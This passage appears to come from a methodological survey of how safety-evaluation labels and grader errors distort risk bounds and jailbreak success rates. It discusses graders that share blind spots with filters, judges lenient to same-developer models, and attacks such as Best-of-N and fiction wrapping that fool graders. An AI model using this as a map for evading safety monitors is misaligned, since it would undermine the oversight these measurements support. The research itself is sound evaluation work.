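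The break-even rate explains why the direction differs. On the answers where the experts agreed, the suite missed 72 of XiYan's 93 wrong answers (77%) and rejected 36 of its 371 right ones (10%). For Kwai, it missed 53 of 94 wrong answers (56%) and rejected 72 of 371 right ones (19%). The break-even rate is therefore about 11% for XiYan and 26% for Kwai. Both models were wrong about 20% of the time, which is above XiYan's break-even rate and below Kwai's. An operator who measured the suite's error rates on one model and applied them to the other would have made a bad correction.

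### Why the stricter source was wrong

An AI reviewer later examined every answer that had failed on the suite. Of these, 521 had passed on the single database, and the reviewer judged 26% of those 521 to be real errors. It attributed 37% to ambiguous questions, 21% to faulty reference queries and 16% to unrealistic data in the extra databases.

Running the reference query exposed some faults. One reference searches for the student "timmothy ward" in lower case, but the database stores the name with capitals, so the search finds nothing. Both automatic sources then reject a model that returns the student's phone number.

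A preregistered audit by two other experts supported the AI reviewer on faulty references. The experts found a defect in 54.8% of the questions the reviewer had flagged, compared with 20.0% of a comparison group in which the suite had also rejected answers. This difference exceeded the 25 points that the audit's rule required. People have not checked the reviewer's other categories.

The census also shows the danger of auditing only rejected answers. When Liu and colleagues applied the reviewer's verdicts to all the rejected answers and only those, the certificates looked too cautious, with risks 3.4 to 5.0 points below those reported on random splits. The expert labels, which also included accepted answers, reversed that conclusion for both models they covered. A safety team that rechecks only flagged outputs would have the same problem.

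### When the labels and the score share a source

The databases also determine which candidate queries fall into the same group, and so affect the confidence score. Liu and colleagues built four such scores for each model, once with the single database and once with the suite, and measured how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones. In all 16 combinations of score and model, the score looked better when the labels came from the same source used to build it. Two scores that used only the model's own probabilities did not show this pattern.

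This comparison was post hoc, but a preregistered test then used the expert labels to check whether scores built with the suite were better. Under suite labels, the main score led its single-database version by 9.2 points for Kwai and 8.3 for XiYan. Under expert labels, it led by 7.0 points for Kwai but only 1.5 for XiYan, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The preregistered verdict was "mixed".

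The equivalent risk in safety work is a filter and a grader that share training data or a base model. *X-AgentRed* (2026), which attacks AI agents that act for a user across several online services, gives a hint of this. With Opus 5 as the judge, the rate of harmful outcomes was 46.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the rates were 23.6% and 19.6%. Each model had a lower rate under the judge from its own developer. Four models are too few to show favouritism, and GPT-5.6 was also the more lenient judge for the other two.

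### Missing evidence is not a negative label

Sometimes a label source gives no verdict. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model translates a problem and a proposed answer into a formal statement, and software searches for a proof. The search can fail because the answer is wrong, but also because the translation is faulty or the proof is too hard to find.

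The first translator tested led to a proof of at least one proposed answer for only 28% of 378 mathematics problems. Counting every missing proof as a wrong answer would therefore give an error rate of at least 72%, but the model's most frequent answer was right about 91% of the time.

Proofs could also be misleading. The leading proved answer was correct 96% of the time when at least three quarters of the model's sampled answers agreed with a proved answer, but only 20% of the time when fewer than a quarter did, though the latter figure rests on about ten problems. Many proofs were of the wrong statement. For a problem whose answer is 129, one formal statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. Bourigault and colleagues estimate from one annotator's manual audit of 45 examples that about 43% of the proved statements captured the problem.

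The method treats unproved answers as unresolved. It accepts a proved answer only if enough of the sampled answers have proofs and no unproved rival is too common. It uses the benchmark's reference answers to bound the error rate among accepted answers. With the first translator, the strict version could not certify a 15% limit on that error rate for any of 20 data splits. With a translator specialised in proofs, it certified that limit on 17 splits, accepting answers to about 48% of problems, and 98% of those answers were correct.

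Violation labels need the same care. Suppose the annotators in the 3,000-output example find 18 violations but can't judge 12 other outputs, perhaps because they know too little chemistry. The system meets a 1% limit if the operator counts those 12 as safe, which gives an upper bound of 0.89%, but fails if the operator counts them as violations, which raises the bound to about 1.4%. The operator could also drop the 12, which barely changes the 0.89%, but would then be assuming that outputs nobody could judge break the rules no more often than the rest.

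### What carries over to harm

Harm labels vary with their source at least as much. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same answers from two models under attack. On 520 answers from Llama-3, the HarmBench classifier counted 1.9% as successful attacks and OpenAI's moderation tool counted 7.7%. One annotator's labels gave a rate of 5.0%. The exact binomial upper bounds for the two tools would be about 3.2% and 9.9%, so the model would pass a 5% limit with the first tool and fail it with the second.

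Some of these differences were plain errors. The moderation tool, which is given only the answer, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Others reflected different definitions of harm. Simple phrase matching counts any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, while the human guideline counted fake news as harmful only if it had a plausible harmful consequence. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five had developed their own definition of harm.

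The test itself doesn't carry over to harm labels. An SQL expert can run a query and look at the result, but no one can run a chatbot's answer to see whether it is harmful. An audit of harm labels can therefore check whether labellers followed a policy, but it can't establish by experiment that the policy separates harmful answers from harmless ones correctly.

People can still agree closely when the rule is clear. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators working from the original rubric agreed on whether the response was unsafe in 182 of 183 cases. If annotators can't agree, a wider interval may be the wrong remedy. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports a category as "not measurable" when annotators' agreement on it is too low, on the grounds that even a wide interval implies there is something well defined to measure.

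### What a report should state

A reader needs to know who or what assigned the labels and, if it was a grader model, its version, prompt and cut-off. Wan and colleagues found that changing the cut-off alone could change a rate from 4.6% to 1.3% on the same scores. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) rightly describes its bounds as guarantees of agreement with human labels, not certificates of correctness.

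The report should also include the policy text that the labellers applied. This is often impossible with inherited labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* notes that BeaverTails, the source of some labels in the guardrail certificates described earlier, provides no detailed annotation guidelines. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) judges each answer against a written policy boundary, but keeps its judge prompts and the rules linking queries to policies private, so outsiders can't fully check the labels.

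Readers also need to know how the labellers settled ties and what they saw before voting. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts labelled responses without seeing each other's verdicts or any automatic verdicts, and reviewed disagreements only after recording their own labels. If the project's leader breaks ties, as happened in the audit of the SQL reference queries, the report should also give the result for each expert alone. In that audit, the difference was 34.8 points after tie-breaking, compared with 36.2 points using one expert's labels and 27.7 using the other's.

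Finally, the operator should report the bound for at least two label sources. Suppose annotators flag 18 of the 3,000 outputs and a model grader flags 27. The bounds are 0.89% and about 1.2%, so only the first is below a 1% limit. If 12 outputs have both flags, the labels differ on 21 outputs, which an expert can read in an afternoon. The expert should also read a random sample of the outputs that neither source flagged, since both can miss the same violations.

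### The objection that experts are fallible too

An audit replaces one set of labels with another, which can also be wrong. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three annotators reviewed the same 76 responses that a model judge had called unsafe. The annotators relabelled 7, 5 and 15 of these as safe, so the judge's apparent error rate depended heavily on the auditor. Wan and colleagues add that an annotator may accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible.

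Supporters can reply that auditors need only be accurate enough for the question at hand. For XiYan's true risk to be 10%, about half of the answers that the experts called wrong would have to be right. Liu and colleagues also tried nine ways of handling disagreements and unjudged answers, and in all of them the expert-judged risk was at least 6 points above the reported risk. A mistake shared by both experts would not show up in these checks, but it would have to be very common to explain the gap.

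This reply is much weaker for a 1% limit on violations. If two experts err independently, 97.9% agreement means each is wrong on about 1% of items. That error rate is small compared with a gap of 7 or 10 points, but false alarms at that rate would use up the entire limit. Counting only the outputs that both experts flag would nearly eliminate independent false alarms, but it would also drop every violation that either expert missed.

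## Whether annotators disagree through mistakes, unclear policy or different values

Suppose the two sets of flags in the previous section's example came from two people. One flagged 18 of the 3,000 outputs and the other flagged 27, and they both flagged 12 of the same outputs. What an operator should do about the 21 disagreements depends on why the two people disagree.

If the 21 disagreements come from mistakes, each case has a right answer. Assuming the two annotators together found every violation, the sample contains between 12 and 33, and the upper bound on the violation rate is between 0.65% and 1.5%. Reviewing the disputed cases again, or correcting for known error rates, narrows that range. If the policy is unclear, someone has to rewrite it before the annotators relabel the 21 cases. If the annotators have different values, there are two violation rates, 0.6% and 0.9%, and the operator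 has to choose whose judgement to use or calibrate to both.

Using the wrong remedy can do damage. For example, if annotators disagree because they hold different values, fitting an error model treats one person's considered view as noise.

### Inferring the rules a rater follows

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* is the most direct attempt to tell the causes of disagreement apart. The researchers had five language models label answers from BeaverTails about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the samples. The models had no detailed guidelines, so each had to use its own idea of what is safe. The researchers estimate that new human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels, but the estimate extrapolates from models to people and from one kind of harm to all kinds.

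To find out what rules an annotator follows, they had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in the texts, and merged these into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". An embedding model then marked which concepts each text contains. For each annotator, they fitted a simple model that predicts the labels from the concepts, for instance with rules like "unsafe if A and B are both present, or if C is". Comparing two annotators' rules shows where their working policies differ. As a check, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted rules reflected the difference.

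The fitted models reproduced only 71% to 83% of the model annotators' labels, depending on the annotator and the dataset. Their error rate is therefore at least as high as the disagreement rate between most pairs of annotators. The models are accurate enough to suggest where two policies diverge, but not to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

The researchers also applied the method to people, and attribute the differences they found to all three causes. Their example of a mistake is the misread instruction mentioned in the first section. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the user was hateful, even though the chatbot had answered safely. But the method would have found the same rule for a rater who understood the instruction and thought it wrong, because it shows only what raters respond to. Someone still has to judge why. The researchers say that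 unclear policy is often hard to separate from different values, because clarifying a policy usually means making a choice about values.

### Disagreement under a detailed policy

If unclear policy were the main cause, a detailed enough policy should remove most disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) tested this at Cisco with long definitions of three kinds of harm. The harassment definition has more than 300 lines, including decision rules, exclusions and worked examples. Three people and three models from different companies used the definitions to judge whether each of 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, contained an attempt to cause or obtain harm.

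The three people were not unanimous on 301 conversations per 1,000 for non-violent crime, compared with 84 for the three models. The figures were 43 and 38 for harassment, and 23 and 14 for hate speech. Only the difference for non-violent crime is large. The gap for harassment is about two conversations in a sample of 392.

Berlin and Swanda then examined all 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority differed, and found two systematic failures among the human annotators. Some treated the categories as mutually exclusive. For example, they marked a conversation as financial harm but not as non-violent crime, although both applied. Others flagged anything that looked alarming, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the tests in the definition.

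Both count as mistakes here, because the policy covers the case and the annotator didn't follow it. Berlin and Swanda argue that nobody can keep such a long definition in mind while labelling. If so, adding detail to a policy replaces human disagreement caused by unclear policy with disagreement caused by mistakes. Their experiment can't measure the size of this effect, because its human annotators used only the long definitions.

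GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 labelled real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection using both versions of the harassment definition. They disagreed about harmful content in 47 conversations per 1,000 with the one-paragraph version and in 1.5 per 1,000 with the full one. Most of the original disagreement therefore came from the short definition, but the gain in clarity may be smaller than the drop in disagreement. The full definition also narrows the category, for instance by excluding fiction that isn't about real people, and models that flag fewer conversations have fewer to disagree about. If each flags 2 conversations per 1,000, they can disagree on at most 4.

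The leading models still disagreed 191 times under the full definitions. In a hand-checked sample, most of these cases were ambiguous, and each model cited a different provision of the same document. A person could settle them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. Adding text to the definitions could specify a level of suspicion, but choosing that level requires a judgement about which error is worse.

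### Ratings by demographic group

If disagreement came only from random slips, it wouldn't depend on who the raters were. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings that can test this. They recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced as far as possible by age and ethnicity, and had each rate the same 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining ratings were about 60% safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

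The crowd's majority vote differed from the company's safety experts' label on 34% of conversations. In most of these, only the experts considered the conversation unsafe. These experts also define the guidelines that raters follow, so their labels are good evidence of what the policy's owners meant, but weaker evidence that the crowd was wrong about harm.

Some disagreements between groups seem to reflect different values. In one conversation, a user claims that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replies kindly and changes the subject to Mount Everest. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* reports that millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Raters with a college degree, unlike those with a high school education or less, objected to suggesting tea for a cough.

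These comparisons use each group's majority vote, which a single rater can change when the group is evenly divided. Comparing random groups of the same sizes would show how many differences to expect by chance. The analysis also seems to include all 123 raters, so some of the apparent differences may come from the 19 whose work Aroyo and colleagues rejected.

Single demographic categories can also be too coarse to show how annotators differ. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) used statistical models to estimate the effects of several characteristics together. It found no clear effect of ethnicity or gender on its own, but the combination mattered a good deal. Asian women reported fewer safety risks than Asian men, while White and South Asian women reported more than the men in their groups.

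Slips alone are unlikely to explain differences between groups, but those differences don't prove that values are the cause. Groups may also differ in how they read an instruction or how carefully they work. Carelessness has a large effect in DICES because raters answer 16 safety questions about each conversation, and one "yes" marks the whole conversation as unsafe. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions, independently, would mark about 28% of harmless conversations as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

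Which group agreed most depends on how agreement is measured. Latine raters agreed most by a measure of inter-rater reliability, while White raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer.

### What Cohen's kappa can and cannot say

Raw agreement is easy to achieve when violations are rare, because two people who call nearly everything safe will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person flags:

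κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people who flagged 18 and 27 of 3,000 outputs agree on 99.3% of them. If they had placed their flags at random, they would still have agreed on about 98.5%, so κ is only 0.53.

An operator who wants to correct a bound needs a miss rate and a false alarm rate, and κ can't supply them. It treats the two labellers symmetrically and doesn't use a reference label. The same κ of 0.53 fits very different error rates, depending on which outputs are really violations:

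| Outputs that are violations | True rate | First person's miss rate | Second person's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 with both flags | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| The first person's 18 | 0.6% | 0% | 33% |
| The second person's 27 | 0.9% | 56% | 0% |
| All 33 with any flag | 1.1% | 45% | 18% |

The table leaves out violations that both people missed, which would raise the true rate and both miss rates without changing κ.

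κ also changes with the share of outputs that are violations, even when the grader's error rates stay the same. For example, if a grader misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe outputs, its κ with the reference labels is 0.88 when half of all outputs are violations. When 1% are violations, κ falls to 0.46, although raw agreement rises from 94% to 98%. A κ measured on a benchmark full of violations is therefore a poor guide to agreement on released outputs.

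Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, report a κ of 0.64 between a GPT-4o grader and human annotators on 3,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages. The κ among the annotators was 0.67, so the grader agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but its errors could still be mostly misses or mostly false alarms. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri suggest that many differences involve borderline cases, because the grader's κ rises from 0.64 to 0.67 when close labels such as "ambiguous" and "unsafe" count as partial agreement, though such a small rise is weak support for that explanation.

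### Disagreement among model graders

Model graders don't make mistakes from fatigue, so their disagreements may come mainly from policy. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three safety classifiers on answers to harmful questions. LlamaGuard flagged 14% of the answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. The totals are similar, but pairwise κ was only 0.47 to 0.66 because the classifiers flagged different answers. On fraud and scams, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% and WildGuard 16.2%. On assault, ShieldGemma flagged 26% and LlamaGuard 8%.

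Random mistakes wouldn't produce gaps like these. ShieldGemma applies four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and none of them is obviously about fraud. A large part of the disagreement therefore probably comes from differences between the developers' policies. Averaging the three classifiers would combine those policies into a new one that none of the developers wrote.

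Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six general-purpose models judge answers using the same instructions and six criteria, including whether each answer was safe, was a refusal and contained warnings. On questions about violence and similar overt harms, the models' safety verdicts matched 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for more than two raters, was 0.60. On regulated advice and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, the verdicts matched 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, meaning agreement was slightly worse than chance.

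Much of this disagreement comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged most of the advice unsafe because a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The other models mostly accepted the advice. If one grader flagged everything and five flagged nothing, they would match on 67% of pairs and have an alpha of about −0.2. Haiku applied a coherent policy that the instructions apparently didn't rule out.

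Graders also agree much more about what an answer visibly contains than about how to evaluate it. For overt harms, alpha was 0.90 for whether the answer was a refusal but 0.03 for whether it was culturally sensitive.

But models also make errors that resemble slips. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated each answer into five languages and had the same grader judge every version. On advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts 87% of the time, with an alpha of 0.46. Faulty translations could explain some of the mismatches, but in one case the model called a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning and called the English original safe even though it lacked one too.

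### Agreement through shared training

Close agreement among models is weaker evidence for a clear policy than the same agreement among people who learned to label independently. If three model graders trained on similar data all miss the same 40% of violations, they agree perfectly but are wrong about those cases. Clearer policy wording would also produce unanimous labels, so unanimity alone doesn't show whether the policy is clear or the graders share a mistake.

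Berlin and Swanda recognise this risk, and use models from different companies because models from one company tend to share biases. That helps, but different companies may still train on much of the same public text. Their method also increases agreement by revising each definition wherever models disagree about it, so the definition gradually comes to suit how models interpret it. They tested the finished definitions on conversations they hadn't used for revision. This rules out simple overfitting to the examples, but models could still agree on an interpretation of a definition that differs from how people interpret it.

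In the HarmBench test, the models' labels were closer to expert adjudication than labels based on any shorter definition. This is better evidence than the models' agreement with each other.

### Studies that separate the causes

The simplest way to measure slips is to have the same person label the same outputs twice. In *ToxiFrench* (2025), an annotator relabelled 500 French comments for toxicity and gave the same answer 97–98% of the time. A second annotator agreed with the first on about 90%. If slips are independent, the first annotator's self-agreement implies a slip rate of roughly 1–1.5%. Two annotators with that slip rate would disagree on 2–3% of comments through slips alone, so the remaining 7–8 percentage points of disagreement would come from consistent differences between them.

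This calculation assumes that the second annotator is equally careful and that the first didn't remember the earlier answers. Like any method based on repeated labelling, it also misses consistent mistakes, such as a misread instruction. The same caution applies to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which statistically separates item difficulty, annotators' lasting tendencies and the way particular pairs of annotators agree or diverge. Its case study, on whether one sentence follows from another, found systematic variation instead of random noise. Such variation can come from different values, but also from a misunderstanding that some annotators share.

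*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) had expert annotators revisit 47 English Reddit comments after seeing each other's answers. They corrected their own mistakes and then classified the remaining disagreements. They had disagreed about whether a comment's implied message was positive, neutral or negative on 45% of comments, and mistakes explained 21 of those 45 percentage points. They had disagreed about what kind of claim the comment made on 62%. Only 11 of those 62 points came from mistakes, while 23 came from answers that were both correct and 15 from different but defensible readings.

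The mix of causes differed between two questions about the same comments, so a share measured on one task may not hold for another. The study also covered only comments that annotators had already agreed were toxic or agreed were not. It therefore doesn't show why people disagree about whether a comment is toxic, which is the judgment a violation bound uses.

Talking to annotators can reveal causes of disagreement that the labels alone don't show. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a second radiologist flagged more answer options as risky than the first. For the label on contradicting the evidence, both later confirmed that they had understood the rule the same way but applied different thresholds. Stating how strong a contradiction must be might have helped, but rewording the rule wouldn't have.

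A team can measure the effect of unclear policy by editing the policy and having annotators relabel the outputs they disagreed on. This needs a control group, because some labels change on a second look even if the policy stays the same. Suppose two annotators disagree on 60 outputs. They relabel a random 30 under the old policy and still disagree on 24, then relabel the other 30 under the new policy and still disagree on 9. Slips would account for about 20% of the disagreements and unclear policy for another 50%, leaving 30% for different values or policy gaps that the edit didn't close. With only 30 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the share due to slips runs from about 8% to 39%, so a real study would need several hundred contested outputs.

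For the remaining cases, annotators can say separately what the policy requires and what they think it should require, and give their reasons. Two annotators who agree on what it requires but not on what it should require have different values, but they can still produce consistent labels. If they disagree about what it requires, the policy probably needs more work.

A study limited to disagreements can't find mistakes that annotators share. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) partly addresses this. Two people labelled 27,819 cases by what a system should do, from allowing the request to refusing it, and agreed on 85.5%. The researchers sent all 4,032 disagreements to adjudication, along with 932 cases in which the two people agreed but a model disagreed with them. Mistakes that the model shared with both people would still go undetected.

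## Whether labelling errors hide violations or invent them

False alarms invent violations, which makes a bound conservative and costly. Misses hide violations, and enough of them make the bound false.

Much of the dispute about noisy labels therefore depends on which error is more common among released outputs. That depends on how common violations are as well as on the labeller, as the break-even rate implies, so a test result from one set of outputs can be wrong for another.

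### Error rates on human-labelled answers

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four graders with the majority vote of three human annotators on each of 596 answers from HarmBench. One grader was a classifier trained for this task, and the others were small general-purpose models prompted to grade.

Gao reports recall, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and precision, the share of a grader's flags that are correct. Together with the paper's counts, these figures imply that about 270 of the answers (45%) were violations. The error rates below follow from these numbers.

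| Grader | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 3% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94% | 1% | 3% |

The classifier wrongly flags more answers than it wrongly passes, and the general models do the opposite. Gao did not tune the general models' prompts, so better prompts or larger models might miss fewer violations. Gao also found that graders can be misled into calling an answer safe while its harmful content stays the same.

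Specialised guard models can miss many violations too. *Who Judges the Judges?* tested seven of them on Chinese-language answers to disguised harmful requests. About 20% of the answers were violations. The models missed 36% to 77% of these, and their false alarm rates ranged from 3% to 69%. On this set, four of the seven would give too low a violation rate and two too high a rate. The seventh, Qwen3Guard, would give about 15% if its "disputed" verdicts count as safe and 24% if they count as unsafe.

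The reference labels in that test came mostly from other language models, and experts checked a sample. If those models miss some of the same violations as the guard models, the true miss rates are higher than the measured ones.

### How the violation rate changes the direction

WildGuard had the highest miss rate of the seven (77%) and the lowest false alarm rate (3%). If 20% of answers were violations, it would flag about 7% of all answers. If 1% were violations and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 3.3%, because false alarms on the many safe answers would far outnumber the missed violations.

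That calculation assumes that WildGuard would also wrongly flag 3% of ordinary outputs. This is doubtful, because the safe answers in the test were responses to disguised harmful requests, and a guard model is much less likely to flag a recipe. If its false alarm rate on ordinary outputs were 0.1%, the measured violation rate would be about 0.33% when the true rate is 1%. The bound could therefore be about three times too high or three times too low, depending on the false alarm rate for ordinary outputs. The benchmark can't measure that rate because it contains no ordinary requests.

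Published error rates can be misleading because papers divide errors by different totals. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked a grader on 270 answers. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but these are 26 misses and 10 false alarms divided by all 270 answers. It treats its measured attack success rates as lower bounds.

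The reported precision implies that about 195 of the answers were violations and 75 were safe, so the miss rate and the false alarm rate are both about 13%. Misses outnumbered false alarms only because most of the answers were violations. If 1% of outputs were violations, a grader with these error rates would flag about 14% of all outputs.

### Checking only the flagged outputs

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected a much larger set of human labels. They sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models, directly and with four attack methods, and ran an initial grader on the answers. People then rated 6,642 answers that this grader flagged, on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

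The paper counts 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones but reverses their percentages, giving 78% and 22%. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer answers at each higher rating. If so, nearly four in five of the first grader's flags were false alarms.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other graders on 2,746 of these answers. Half the answers for each combination of model and attack were harmful. On average the graders did only slightly better than guessing, and their accuracy varied with both the model and the attack. On direct requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Changing the cut-off would not have helped much. One grader, JailJudge, had only a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful Llama answer above a random harmless one, depending on the attack.

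The same HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's test. Some of the difference from the near-chance result probably arises because people there labelled only the answers the first grader had flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any grader gets right. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to contested answers and understates how accurate graders are on everything a model writes.

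Schwinn and colleagues correct a reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision. The correction matters most for Best-of-N, an attack that can try up to 10,000 variations of a request and succeeds if the grader flags any of the answers. In their main example, Best-of-N has the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

Repeated attempts give a grader more chances to raise a false alarm. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) that a grader with a 1% false alarm rate would count about 40% of requests as successful attacks after 50 attempts at each, even if every answer were harmless. This assumes that the false alarms are independent.

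Gao recommends the same correction, but it removes false alarms without restoring missed violations. For Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's test, the correction lowers the reported rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, although 45% of the answers were violations. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also can't show how many violations the first grader missed, because nobody labelled the answers it had marked safe. Schwinn and colleagues explain that most of these answers were obvious refusals and would have used up their labelling budget.

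In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two researchers labelled 100 answers that GPT-4o-mini had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe, without seeing any automatic verdict. They found only 1 false alarm among the answers called unsafe, but 13 violations among those called safe.

The paper concludes that its harmful-response rates are "mild under-estimates", but the underestimation could be more than mild. If GPT-4o-mini flags 10% of a model's answers, and violations make up 99% of the flagged answers and 13% of the rest, as in the paper's sample, the true rate is about 22%. The 13% may be too high for most deployed models, though, because part of the sample came from models without their built-in safety training.

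### When unequal errors reverse a ranking

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that when the same grader judges two systems, its errors generally cancel out of the comparison only if it has the same miss rate and the same false alarm rate on both systems.

In one example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the grader labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. But its labels give a success rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. These figures imply that the grader misses 10% of successful attacks and counts 30% of failed attacks as successes on the first system, compared with 24% and 16% on the second.

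Unequal errors can also reverse the ranking of two systems, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Suppose system A has a true violation rate of 2% and system B has 1%, and the grader wrongly flags 0.2% of safe outputs from each. The grader misses 70% of A's violations, because they are subtle, but only 10% of B's. The observed rates are 0.8% for A and 1.1% for B, so with enough data, A passes a 1% limit and B fails it.

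In the database study described earlier, XiYan's certificates looked less risky than Kwai's under the test suite's labels but riskier under the experts' labels.

Rankings of attacks can also depend on the grader. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into less common languages had the highest success rate, 96%, under phrase matching, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. It had the lowest, 2.7%, under a language model grader that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

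Many of those successes were clearly phrase-matching errors, since 31 of the 50 final answers the researchers read from one model only translated the request back into English. But a rule-based grader can also hide violations. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase detector labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

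Another attack wraps the request in a science-fiction story. A trained classifier labelled none of the answers as successes, while the language model labelled 37% as successes. It is less clear which grader was right here, because Nguyen and colleagues had no human reference labels for these answers. They caution that evaluators may disagree because they define success differently.

### Blind spots that the grader shares with the filter

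The error rates given so far are averages over a test set, but a safety bound describes only the outputs that a filter releases. Suppose a system drafts 100 outputs that are violations, and its filter stops 90 and releases 10. A grader misses 9 of the 90 stopped violations and 5 of the 10 released ones. The grader's miss rate is 14% over all 100 violations but 50% on the released ones.

As in the earlier example with blatant and subtle violations, correcting with the average miss rate gives the wrong answer. If the 10 violations are among 800 released outputs and there are no false alarms, the true violation rate is 1.25%, but the corrected estimate is 0.73%, which is below a 1% limit.

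The miss rate is higher on released outputs because the grader tends to miss the same violations as the filter. If their misses were independent, the grader would miss an average of 1.4 of the 10 released violations instead of 5.

The filter's and the grader's misses have a correlation of about 0.35 in this example, but a weaker correlation would also raise the grader's miss rate on released violations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model graders, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.21, the grader here would miss about 36% of released violations. This figure is only a rough guide, because they measured correlations among graders rather than between a filter and a grader.

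Shared false alarms lower the bound further. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of all safe drafts, but the filter wrongly withholds most of these. The grader's false alarm rate on released outputs might then be only 0.2%. The break-even rate is 12.5% with the overall miss and false alarm rates of 14% and 2%, so a 1% limit looks safe. But with the rates on released outputs, 50% and 0.2%, the break-even rate is only 0.4%, which is below that limit. Shared errors therefore produce more misses and fewer false alarms among the released outputs, where the bound applies.

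Some violations are hard for any grader to recognise, which makes a positive correlation between graders' errors more likely. But the errors could also be complementary, because a grader that understands context might catch the violations that a phrase-matching filter misses.

The random-flip experiments described earlier can't show the effect of shared blind spots, because a random flip doesn't depend on the output's content. Flipping 14% of violation labels at random would hide 1.4 of the 10 released violations on average, just as independent misses would. A more relevant test would flip the labels of the violations with the lowest risk scores. This would show how much damage shared errors could do, but not how common they are.

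### Graders related to the filter or the tested model

The grader and the filter are more likely to share a blind spot if they have the same base model or similar training data. A grader related to the tested model may also share that model's blind spots, and these matter because a model trained to refuse requests it recognises as harmful will mostly produce violations it doesn't recognise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes this as a conflict of interest.

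*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect on questions with known answers. Graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the same provider or family. They marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves.

In the study of safety advice by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini may have graded its own answers too leniently. It wrote all the answers and was also one of the six graders. It gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict in all six languages, apparently "safe". But most of the other graders accepted the advice too, and there are no human labels to show whether GPT-4o-mini was too lenient.

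Using a grader from another company helps only somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier graders, including those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of grader.

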